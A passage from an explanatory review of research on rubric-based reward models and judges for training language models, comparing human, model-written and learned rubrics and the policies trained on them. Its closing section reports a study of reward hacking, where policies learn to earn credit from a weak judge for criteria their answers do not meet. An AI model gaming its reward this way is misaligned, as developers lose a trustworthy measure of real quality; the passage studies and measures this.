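On average, the judges were right 50% of the time without a rubric, 56% with their own and 83% with a human-written one. Guessing would score 50%, and two judges did worse than that because the filter selects for pairs that look misleading. These judges would do much better on ordinary pairs.

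A second study also found that human rubrics help, but it found no average benefit from self-written ones. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five judges on the same benchmark. GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.1% with the human rubrics, close to the earlier 84.7%. The five judges averaged 57.3% with self-written rubrics and 57.4% with no rubric. Individual changes ranged from a 7.9-point gain to a 6.1-point loss. GPT-4o-mini's own rubrics raised its accuracy by 6.5 points in the first study and lowered it by 4.3 in the second. Both studies used the same pairs, so the difference probably comes from the prompts.

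Zhang and colleagues also compared the model-written criteria with the human ones. Depending on the method, the model-written rubrics covered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the models' criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics. The paper calls this second share the hallucination rate, but it also includes any sensible criteria that the annotators left out.

Writing more criteria didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Human criteria were far more useful, even in small numbers. Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.4% of the time with two chosen at random, and 85.3% with eight. Deleting criteria mattered far less in *CDRRM*, but its test pairs were probably much easier.

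The models' rubrics mostly restate what the user asked for and miss what a careful person would add. One user wanted Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries and handles "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human-written rubric required the answer to acknowledge this and define which cases it covers. The model's rubric required a particular software library and treated "all the cases" as a requirement. The judge using the model's rubric preferred code that falsely claimed to be complete over an honest partial solution.

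The same weakness is worse for unsafe requests. A rubric derived from such a request may list what the user wants, and a refusal then fails every item. On the safety questions, DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 33.8% without a rubric, 31.3% with its own and 95.0% with a human one. These questions make up only 7% of the benchmark, about 80 pairs, but the human rubric's lead is far too large to be chance.

How a judge applies a rubric matters less than who wrote the rubric. With human-written criteria and Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, two checklist methods scored 80.6% and 83.0%, and the pairwise method from *OpenRubrics* scored 85.3%.

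Judges still made mistakes when given the human rubrics. In one case, the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one answer didn't provide it, but chose that answer anyway because its explanation was better. In another case, both answers failed an essential requirement, and the judge chose the one that met four of the five criteria.

The 26-point average gap between human and self-written rubrics partly reflects a person's judgment about what each question needs, as well as how well each side writes criteria. To get the same improvement in training, a developer would have to pay people for that judgment on every question or find a model that can supply it.

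### Teaching a judge to distrust a rubric

A judge could also benefit from poor rubrics if it knew when to ignore them. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) first tested how much a rubric's quality affects a judge. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Tulu3-8B and the stronger Qwen3-8B, to reason about two answers and pick the better one. Each model then wrote five rubrics for each hard pair from RM-Bench, and GPT-5 rated each rubric from 1 to 5.

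On 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric and one poor one, Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time with no rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a poor one. The figures for Tulu3-8B were 50.3%, 58.5% and 39.6%. Rubrics chosen at random made little difference to either model's accuracy.

The good rubrics had an advantage because GPT-5 chose them partly for how well they separated the preferred answer from the other one. But the test shows that the judges follow their rubrics, including bad ones. With a poor rubric, Qwen3-8B did no better than chance on pairs where it had been right three times in five.

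C2 teaches the judge to recognise such rubrics without any human labels for them. For each preference pair in the training data, a model writes 16 rubrics. The method measures how far each one moves the model towards the preferred answer, using

margin = ln(probability of the preferred answer / probability of the other answer).

Suppose the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.60 without a rubric, which is a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.80 produces a margin of 1.39 and counts as helpful. One that lowers it to 0.30 produces a margin of −0.85 and counts as misleading. A rubric that lowers it only to 0.55 counts as neither, because the model would still choose correctly.

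C2 keeps the most helpful rubric and the most misleading one from each set of 16. It trains the rubric writer to prefer the helpful kind, and trains the judge to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before choosing an answer. If the judge labels the rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without the rubric.

| Rubric | Tulu3-8B, average of 4 benchmarks | Qwen3-8B, average of 4 benchmarks |
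|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| Written by the same model | 52.8% | 75.6% |
| Written by Qwen3-32B | 70.4% | 78.4% |
| C2 | 58.3% | 78.5% |

C2 adds more than 3 points for both models. It uses about 2.5 times as much text per judgment, but the extra computation doesn't explain the gain. On RewardBench, C2 stayed about 2 to 3 points ahead of the judge without rubrics when that judge voted over enough samples to use the same amount of text.

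C2 also loses less accuracy when rubrics are bad. The ordinary Qwen3-8B judge scored about 73% when nine in ten rubrics were good and 52% when nine in ten were poor, while C2 fell only from about 76% to 70%. Tulu3-8B was worse at telling good rubrics from poor ones. When most rubrics were good, its C2 version scored slightly lower than the ordinary judge, apparently because it rejected some useful ones.

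Kawabata and Sugawara conclude that learning when to trust a rubric matters more than writing better ones. On three benchmarks, replacing the trained rubric writer with the original model lowered scores by 1.2 points for Tulu3-8B and 1.5 for Qwen3-8B. Replacing the trained judge with the ordinary one lowered them by 1.8 and 2.3. These differences are small, and the comparison somewhat favors their conclusion, because the ordinary judge had never trained with rubrics of any kind and so lacked practice in using good ones as well as in rejecting bad ones. Misleading examples are more clearly useful. Training both the writer and the judge without them lowered scores by 3.6 points for Tulu3-8B and 2.8 for Qwen3-8B.

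As in CDRRM, the rubric writer in C2 is given both answers, and its rubrics begin with a passage of reasoning. This may explain some of the 15.4 points that Tulu3-8B gained from Qwen3-32B's rubrics, since Tulu3-8B is a weak judge and could be adopting the much stronger model's judgment of the two answers.

### Learning the criteria from preferences

Sun and colleagues argue that self-written rubrics fail because they describe good answers in general, with criteria such as clarity that most decent answers meet. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics, instead learns which criteria distinguish between two closely matched answers.

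A language model reads preference pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset with human labels, and proposes criteria that tell the two answers apart. This produces a bank of about 1,000 criteria that the method can reuse for any question. A small network reads the question and gives each criterion a relevance, α, which is zero for most of them. Each criterion also has a learned weight, w. For every relevant criterion, a judge compares the answers and returns a number, z. One part of z is 1, 0 or −1, depending on which answers pass, and the other adds or subtracts 0.25 for the better answer. The first answer wins if

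F = sum of (α × w × z)

is positive.

Suppose two criteria are relevant to the burn question, safety warnings (α × w = 0.6) and detail (α × w = 0.2). The first answer passes on safety warnings and the second fails, so z is 1.25. Both pass on detail but the second is better, so z is −0.25. F is then 0.6 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.70, so the first answer wins.

Training minimizes the standard Bradley-Terry loss, with F as the difference between the two scores, and discourages the network from choosing near-duplicate criteria. After each round, the method finds the pairs it still gets wrong or barely gets right. A model writes plausible but worse answers to the questions in those pairs, and the method uses these answers to find new criteria. After three rounds the bank is fixed, and the judge applies the six criteria with the highest values of α × w to each new question.

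With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this method scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 59.0% for self-written rubrics and 83.1% for human-written ones. The same bank scored between 77.4% and 82.4% with four other judges, so its accuracy isn't specific to the model that built it.

Most of this success comes from the learned weights. When Sun and colleagues kept the same selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%, losing 18.5 of the 23.8 points by which the method beat self-written rubrics. The method works mainly as a trained reward model that takes readable criteria as inputs, and much less as a way of writing better rubrics.

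The learned criteria reach nearly the same accuracy as the human ones, but they get a different set of pairs right. Both were right on 69.6% of the pairs, close to the 68.8% (0.828 × 0.831) expected if their mistakes were unrelated. When one user asked for help polishing a personal statement, the human rubric required a revised text, while the learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions.

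RubricBench draws on HelpSteer3, among other datasets, which may have helped. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long runs of text with the test questions, but the remaining examples can still reflect the same labellers' preferences.

The results on three general benchmarks are less impressive. The table gives the average over 12 categories and the score on precise instruction following. Skywork-Reward-V2 is an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters that is not given a rubric.

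| Scorer | Average of 12 categories | Precise instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, no rubric | 87.0% | 67.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, its own rubrics | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, learned criteria | 87.2% | 81.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 90.3% | 64.1% |
| Rubric-ARM | 68.1% | 53.1% |

Self-written rubrics lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 8.5 points on average. The learned criteria produced a small gain overall, but it came entirely from the precise instructions category. Without that category, they would score about 1 point below the judge with no rubric.

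Rubric-ARM's average is far below the 74.8% that Xu and colleagues reported because the second study included categories that the first didn't, such as safety in RewardBench 2, where it scored 40.0%. On the four categories the studies share, it scored at least as high in the second study. Its rubrics didn't help a stronger judge either. On RubricBench, GPT-OSS-120B scored 52.0% with them and 55.2% without.

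### Where criteria help and where they get in the way

One explanation for these mixed results is that criteria help a weak judge when the requirements are explicit, but hurt when they replace a sound overall judgment. Two studies let us compare the same judge with and without a rubric on both kinds of question.

| Judge | Source of the rubric | Precise instructions, without → with | Ordinary chat, without → with |
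|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.2% → 42.5% | 89.6% → 79.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | The judge itself | 67.5% → 70.2% | 96.1% → 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Learned from preferences | 67.5% → 81.9% | 96.1% → 95.5% |

All three rows fit the explanation, but precise instruction following is an extreme case. On the five tests of explicit instructions in *OpenRubrics*, the rubric raised Gemini's accuracy by an average of 9.5 points, compared with 3.2 on the other five tests. Leaving out precise instruction following lowers the first average to 4.6. On one of the remaining instruction tests, Gemini was right only 59.2% of the time without the rubric, and adding it raised accuracy by just 1.8 points. Explicit requirements and a weak judge therefore don't guarantee a large gain.

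It seems to matter more whether the rubric includes something the judge would otherwise miss. Gemini gained 16.2 points on Focus, where the wrong answers address a slightly different question. A rubric that restates the user's request would make that mistake easier to notice. Gemini gained only 0.7 points on the chat pairs in RM-Bench, many of which differ by an inserted factual error. A criterion like "is factually accurate" doesn't help the judge determine whether Schrödinger's cat illustrates superposition or entanglement.

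Rubrics harm strong judges partly because these judges have few mistakes to correct and many correct choices to reverse. Suppose a rubric corrects half of a judge's mistakes but reverses a tenth of its correct choices. A judge that is right 55% of the time improves to 0.9 × 55 + 0.5 × 45 = 72%, while one that is right 91% of the time falls to 0.9 × 91 + 0.5 × 9 = 86%. With these invented rates, the rubric helps any judge with accuracy below about 83% and hurts any judge above that. GPT-OSS-120B was right on 91.1% of RM-Bench's "normal" comparisons, where the two answers have the same style. Its own rubrics lowered its accuracy to 72.5%, so they reversed at least a fifth of its correct choices.

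Weak judges can gain the most from rubrics, but usually not from rubrics they write themselves, because those tend to be weak. Gunjal and colleagues reported that rubrics help smaller judges agree better with human preferences. In the C2 experiments, Tulu3-8B gained four times as much as Qwen3-8B from a larger model's rubrics, but Tulu3-8B's own rubrics made it worse. Judges also still differ in accuracy when they are given good criteria. With human rubrics, GPT-4o-mini reached 73.4% on RubricBench, about 9 points below the next-lowest judge.

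Safety is the clearest case where a trained overall judgment does better than criteria. On the two safety categories in the general benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B scored 91.4% and 83.3% without a rubric. The learned criteria lowered these scores to 82.8% and 72.4%, while Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on preference data about safety, scored 95.7% and 96.7%. Human rubrics worked well on the safety questions in RubricBench because the annotators wrote down when an answer should refuse. For unsafe requests, a developer using model-written rubrics would do better to add the refusal requirement by hand or use a reward model trained to judge safety.

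## Do models trained on rubric scores give better answers?

A policy trained on rubric scores usually gives better answers than it did before that training, and better answers than a policy trained on a judge's overall rating. On some tests, but not all, it also beats a policy trained with a good reward model.

"Rubric-conditioned" here means that the judge scores answers using the criteria. The policy writes its answers from the question alone, both during and after training.

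### Rubrics instead of an overall rating

For *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. GPT-4o wrote seven criteria from the reference answer, such as applying the right formula, recommending about 150 units, and explaining why it would be risky to give the full calculated dose of 780 units at first.

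The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the questions, GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 10 with the rubric, and the ratings guided 300 training updates.

The rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms, than a policy trained on the same judge's ratings without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and also graded HealthBench, which may have inflated the HealthBench gain. This is less of a concern for GPQA-Diamond, which is a multiple-choice test. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as "concise" and "contains correct information", worked less well than a separate rubric for each question.

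To find out who should write the rubric, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert-approved answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no other help | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model from the question alone | 32.0% |
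| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer helped almost as much as giving it a rubric written from the question alone. The difference was 0.3 points, although Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly" beat the reference answer. Turning the reference answer into criteria worked best, scoring 4.2 points higher than using the answer directly.

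It is more surprising that the physicians' rubrics didn't come first, since HealthBench scores answers with physicians' criteria. But the 1.1-point difference is probably too small to matter. The paper reports 37.2% elsewhere for what appears to be the same set-up as the last row, so results can apparently vary by more than a point without any change in method.

That variation also makes it hard to say which kinds of criteria matter. Keeping only the "essential" criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, which suggests that the less important ones help. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%.

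The wording of the pitfalls may be part of the problem. The weighted version of the method gives points for meeting each pitfall criterion, but the bicarbonate rubric includes the pitfall "Does not mention the risks" of correcting the acidity too quickly. If that criterion is taken literally, an answer would earn points for leaving the risks out.

Having a rubric mattered more than which model wrote it. Without reference answers, rubrics from six models gave scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. Even those from Qwen-7B, a small model, gave 31.9%, 8 points more than the judge's rating gave without a rubric. The benefit varied by judge, however. In another test with four judges, rubrics improved the trained policy's score by 0.1 to 4.7 points.

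### Checklists against reward models

An overall rating from a judge is a fairly weak baseline. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues also compared rubric scores with two highly rated reward models, Skywork-27B and ArmoRM.

As in their comparison of the two kinds of checklist, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of its own answers. A judge model with 72 billion parameters scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every checklist item 25 times, and they averaged the scores. If a program could check the item exactly, the program's result counted for half of the item's score. They kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. In the rival versions, a different scorer chose the preferred answer.

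| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench: constraints met | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork-27B | 76.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge scoring four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
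| Judge giving one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

Checklists were the only source that improved all five results. They did best on the first three tests, which measure how well a policy follows explicit instructions. Training with Skywork gave better results on the last two, which use general requests. The title's claim is therefore too broad, although it holds for following instructions.

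The comparison with the judge's overall score is the strongest evidence for the checklists, because the same judge produced both. Adding checklists improved every result by 2.9 to 8.0 points. The checking programs explain only part of the improvement. On FollowBench, the policy met every constraint in 70.3% of instructions when trained on the overall score, 73.8% with checklists alone, and 75.3% with checklists and programs.

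When a user asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?", the judge gave an overall score of 100 both to a good translation and to an answer that broke down into fragments of several languages. Using the checklist, it gave the good translation 95.2 and the other answer 0. The checking program gave both answers 100, so it would not have caught the problem on its own.

The policy in these tests already followed instructions fairly well. When Viswanathan and colleagues started from the base model, which hadn't learned to follow instructions, training with checklists raised the share of FollowBench instructions it followed completely from 38.8% to 51.7%. Training it to imitate answers from ordinary conversations raised the share to 55.8%.

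### Why a lower-ranked scorer can train a better policy

The checklist scorer did worse than the reward models on much of RewardBench. It was right 71.4% of the time on safety, compared with 93.0% for Skywork and 90.5% for ArmoRM. On reasoning it scored 88.5%, compared with 98.1% for Skywork and 97.3% for ArmoRM. It scored 80.7% on difficult chat questions, ahead of ArmoRM's 76.8% but well behind Skywork's 89.9%.

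The type of checklist could explain only part of this discrepancy. The RewardBench checklists came from the question alone, whereas the main training used candidate-based ones. But the policy trained on question-only checklists also beat Skywork's on InFoBench and FollowBench.

The selection of training pairs doesn't explain it either. The reward models' data also included only the 40% of pairs with the largest differences. For checklists, whether the researchers chose pairs by total score or by a single item made little difference unless they discarded most of the data.

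A simpler explanation is that the tests measure different abilities. None of the five policy tests was designed to measure safety, so a scorer could judge safety badly without lowering those results. On general requests, which are closer to RewardBench's chat questions, training with Skywork produced the better policy. The results conflict mostly on explicit instructions, where a reward model with a good RewardBench score can still overlook a requirement.

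Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists make the policy attend to the whole instruction. Their evidence comes from "content" constraints, which specify what an open-ended answer must take into account, such as inflation in an answer about interest rates. The policy fully met these constraints in 66.4% of cases after checklist training, compared with 60.0% before training and 52.8% after training with Skywork.

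These percentages are all multiples of 1/125, so the test probably used 125 instructions. If so, checklists improved the result on a net 8 of them. Removing the checking programs lowered the score to 55.2%, or 14 fewer instructions, even though the programs are meant to check only syntax and format. Such a large effect from a seemingly unrelated change suggests that luck contributed to the differences. The suggestion is plausible, but this test only weakly supports it.

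### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Average accuracy can also mislead because training doesn't give every mistake equal importance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the best answers do the most damage. They start from a standard result about where training ends up if it perfectly balances the reward against the penalty for drifting from the starting policy:

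final share of an answer ∝ starting share × e^(reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a policy writes five kinds of answer equally often, with true qualities from 1 to 5, and β is 1. The table compares a correct reward with two faulty ones, each of which swaps the rewards of two neighbouring kinds of answer.

| True quality | Before training | Correct reward | Best two swapped | Worst two swapped |
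|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 20% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 20% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 20% | 23.4% | 63.6% | 23.4% |
| 5 | 20% | 63.6% | 23.4% | 63.6% |
| Average quality | 3.00 | 4.45 | 4.05 | 4.43 |

The two faulty rewards rank the same number of pairs correctly, but the one that swaps the best two answers lowers quality by 0.40 points, while the one that swaps the worst two lowers it by 0.02. A trained policy rarely writes the worst answers, so their order hardly matters. Training harder widens the difference between the two swaps, and with β at 0.5, swapping the best two lowers quality by 0.75 points.

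Zhang and colleagues calculated that a reward that ranks only the best 10% of answers correctly can be nearly as good as a perfect one, once the policy has moved a moderate distance from its start. The calculation assumes that equally good answers always get equal rewards, but a real judge might prefer the longer of two. It also describes only the end of ideal training, so it doesn't show whether a policy that almost never writes an excellent answer will get there.

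A rubric can easily fail to separate the best answers, because several may meet all its criteria. Models seldom write excellent answers early in training, so Zhang and colleagues take them from stronger models. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric from the question, and a judge uses it to score the stronger models' answers. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring answers and revises the rubric to separate them. Repeating the scoring and revision focuses the rubric on what distinguishes the best answers.

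In one case, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and each scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer met that criterion. With this and other changes, the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each version of the rubric. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to that of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the base model. HealthBench and PRBench use expert criteria. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, where they came from 16 leading models.

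| Reward | Health: win rate | HealthBench | Finance: win rate | PRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric from the question alone | 21.7% | 30.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 29.1% | 39.1% | 26.9% |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 31.6% | 42.2% | 28.4% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 33.5% | 48.9% | 29.6% |
| Refined with four great, varied pairs | 34.4% | 35.1% | 49.6% | 30.2% |

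Better answers led to more useful rubrics. Scores on the expert benchmarks improved along with GPT-4.1's preferences, which would be weaker evidence alone because GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics. In longer training runs, policies trained with refined rubrics kept improving for longer before their scores fell.

The unrefined rubric had no advantage over an ordinary reward model. On the health questions, a reward model trained on pairs of the policy's own answers gave a win rate of 26.8% and a HealthBench score of 30.4%, both slightly higher than with the rubric. Adding pairs of strong answers to its training data raised the win rate to 30.7%, but did not raise the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward model learned the surface features of strong answers, while the refined rubrics captured what made them good.

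That may be right, but the two methods also used different models to score answers. The reward model was built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on about 5,000 pairs of each kind, whereas GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model trained on far more data might do better.

Refinement also left many of the errors it was meant to remove. Refining the rubrics with four pairs of great answers raised their agreement with GPT-4.1 on pairs of high-quality answers from 40.3% to 49.2%, counting ties as mistakes. Agreement was 47.9% after refinement with varied pairs, although training on those rubrics produced the better policy.

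### Using a rubric to choose training answers

A rubric can also improve a policy before reinforcement learning starts. For *RubricHub*, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write six answers to each question. They kept the highest-scoring answer if it earned more than 60% of the available points, and otherwise dropped the question. They trained the policy to imitate the 30,000 remaining answers, then trained it on rubric scores by reinforcement learning, with a separate policy for each subject.

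| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base | HealthBench | IFEval | Creative Writing v3 | GPQA-Diamond | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 49.5 | 36.0 | 38.8 | 5.2 |
| Selected answers only | 44.4 | 80.0 | 66.9 | 45.8 | 34.9 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 66.2 | 85.0 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| Both | 69.3 | 92.6 | 70.4 | 58.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen's own trained version, without extended reasoning | 46.7 | 85.6 | 64.6 | 51.1 | 21.0 |

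Reinforcement learning helped more than imitation on every test here except creative writing, although Li and colleagues report that it helped more in every subject. Its gain on GPQA-Diamond is good evidence of real improvement because no judge decides which answers are correct. Imitating the selected answers first made no difference on GPQA-Diamond.

Most of the benefit from imitation probably came from GPT-5.1's ability rather than the rubric. In a separate test, training on one answer per question gave a HealthBench score of 43.6, and training on the best of 12 gave 48.8. The average rubric score of the training answers rose much more, from 63.5 to 79.5. As with West-of-N, some of that rise probably comes from answers the judge overrated.

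Rubric quality had a larger effect. When Li and colleagues replaced the rubrics for the questions in *Rubrics as Rewards* with new ones, the trained policy's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. The new rubrics came from much newer models and a more elaborate process, which may explain why Gunjal and colleagues found only small differences between rubric writers. The newer models may matter more than the process. On Li and colleagues' own medical questions, GPT-5.1's simplest rubrics already gave a score of 60.9, and the full process raised it to 66.2.

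Adding penalties did not help here either; it lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria. The score also varied with the judge, from 60.3 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 66.2 with the much larger gpt-oss-120B.

The final policy scores 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 that Li and colleagues list for GPT-5, but GPT-5 leads on GPQA-Diamond by 85.7 to 58.5. Training on medical rubrics with more than 30 criteria each evidently suits a benchmark that scores answers by criteria, but it doesn't make a small model as capable as a large one.

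Developers have released models trained in related ways. Li and colleagues list Rubicon-preview, DR-Tulu-8B and the 32-billion-parameter medical model Baichuan-M2 as "rubric-based". Zhang and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi K2, a large open model, had it critique answers by weighing criteria against its own judgment of quality. These models differ in size, data and purpose, so we can't tell from their scores how much the rubrics contributed.

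### What human experts preferred

Most of the scores for open-ended answers in these studies depend on one model acting as judge, and the choice of judge can affect the score. In *Autorubric*, which presents an open-source toolkit for grading with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) graded reports by three AI research systems on 65 questions, using 931 criteria written by experts. For the same reports and criteria, OpenAI's system scored 0.620 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 0.771 with Gemini 3 Flash.

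Such a difference matters less when the same judge grades every system, but switching judges also changed the gaps between systems. Google's system led OpenAI's by 0.072 with the first judge and by 0.039 with the second, and only the first lead was statistically significant. A gain of 2 or 3 points from a single judge is therefore weak evidence that one training method is better than another.

Human judgments are rarer, but *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, mainly at Meta, 2025) used them to evaluate a model that writes research plans. A language model read published papers and extracted a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan from each. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Its criteria included full automation, which was part of the stated goal, and an unstated requirement for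 a way to stop revising in time.

The policy, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, wrote plans from the goals alone. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans using the criteria and a reference solution. A criterion counted only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details and justifying choices. Because longer answers score higher on rubrics, plans over 750 words lost one point, which was also the most a plan could get for meeting every criterion.

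Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine learning experts to compare the trained model's plans with the original model's. For each of 100 goals, three experts spent up to 45 minutes each on the comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, plus or minus about 5 percentage points. When all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the original model's twice. The trained model's plans received an average rating of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's.

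| Question to the experts | Preferred the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which investigation is more thorough and sound? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible and less complicated? | 36.4% |

The experts thought the trained model's plans were better overall but harder to carry out. The grader seems to have contributed to that difficulty. During training, its marks for saving cost and effort rose, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger outside judge, fell. After about 120 steps, Claude's overall scores also stopped following the grader's. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, so their result depended partly on using a stronger judge to decide when to stop training.

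Tests with a smaller policy suggest that both parts of the rubric helped. Claude judged that the policy met 12.0% of the criteria before training and 29.7% after training with both parts. Training without the specific criteria raised the share to 20.9%, and training without the general guidelines raised it to 19.8%. But Claude graded with both parts, so leaving either one out also made the training less like the test.

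The models also seem to have learned habits that apply across subjects. A model trained only on medical goals improved by a relative 15% on machine learning goals and 17.5% on goals from recent preprints in other sciences, where it did better than a model trained on preprint goals. A panel of three AI judges produced these figures, and its agreement with the human experts on individual machine learning plans was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.30).

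The human study is strong evidence that rubric rewards can improve answers in ways that experts value. But it compared the trained model only with the same model before that training, so training with an overall rating or an ordinary reward model might have produced a similar improvement.

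## How do models come to meet the criteria without getting better?

A policy can raise its rubric score without improving if the judge credits criteria that its answers don't meet. This can also happen if the rubric leaves out something that matters, because an answer can then meet the criteria and still be worse. A stronger judge largely fixes the first problem but not the second.

"Rubric-conditioned" here again describes the scoring. The judge has the criteria and the policy has only the question, except in one diagnostic test.

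### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on *RubricHub*'s medical and science questions, twice on each subject, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Gunjal and colleagues and Rezaei and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same answers with the same rubrics, and an answer earned the points for a criterion only if all three models agreed that the criterion was met.

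Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all new credits).

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The weak judge's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, and the two sets of scores rose together. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 points on medical questions with the weak judge.

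Some of these wrong credits would occur even if the policy never learned to exploit the judge. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all criteria and wrongly failed about 7%. The panel judged that those answers met about 25% of the criteria. Out of 100 criteria, GPT-4o-mini would credit about 18 correctly and 10 wrongly, so 36% of its credits would be wrong before training began. The same rough calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives 18%, close to its rate throughout training, so its wrong credits look like ordinary mistakes. Most of the rise in GPT-4o-mini's share of wrong credits, from 39% to 65%, seems to come from training.

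HealthBench gave a similar result. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge it reached 0.316. (The paper reports that the first policy lost 25% of its gain, but the scores it lists give 19%.)

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds. The burn examples in this table are invented.

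| Judge's mistake | Share | Criterion | What the answer says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | Warns against ice and butter | "Don't put butter on it." |
| Counts implied content as stated | 34.6% | Says to get medical help if the skin looks white or charred | "Serious burns need a doctor." |
| Accepts a related point as the required one | 29.4% | Recommends cool running water for 20 minutes | "Cool the burn with a damp cloth." |

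The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. In about a third of the mistakes, the criterion combined two or more requirements and the judge overlooked one. Writing each requirement as its own criterion should prevent many of those mistakes, whichever judge a developer uses.

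The panel is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a cheaper way to tell when to stop training. This is the test that uses rubric-conditioned generation. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the method then measures how probable the same answers are without it:

gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with it).

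The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy becomes more likely to write such answers unaided. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not show that the weak-judge policies had stopped improving.

### Points for a worse answer

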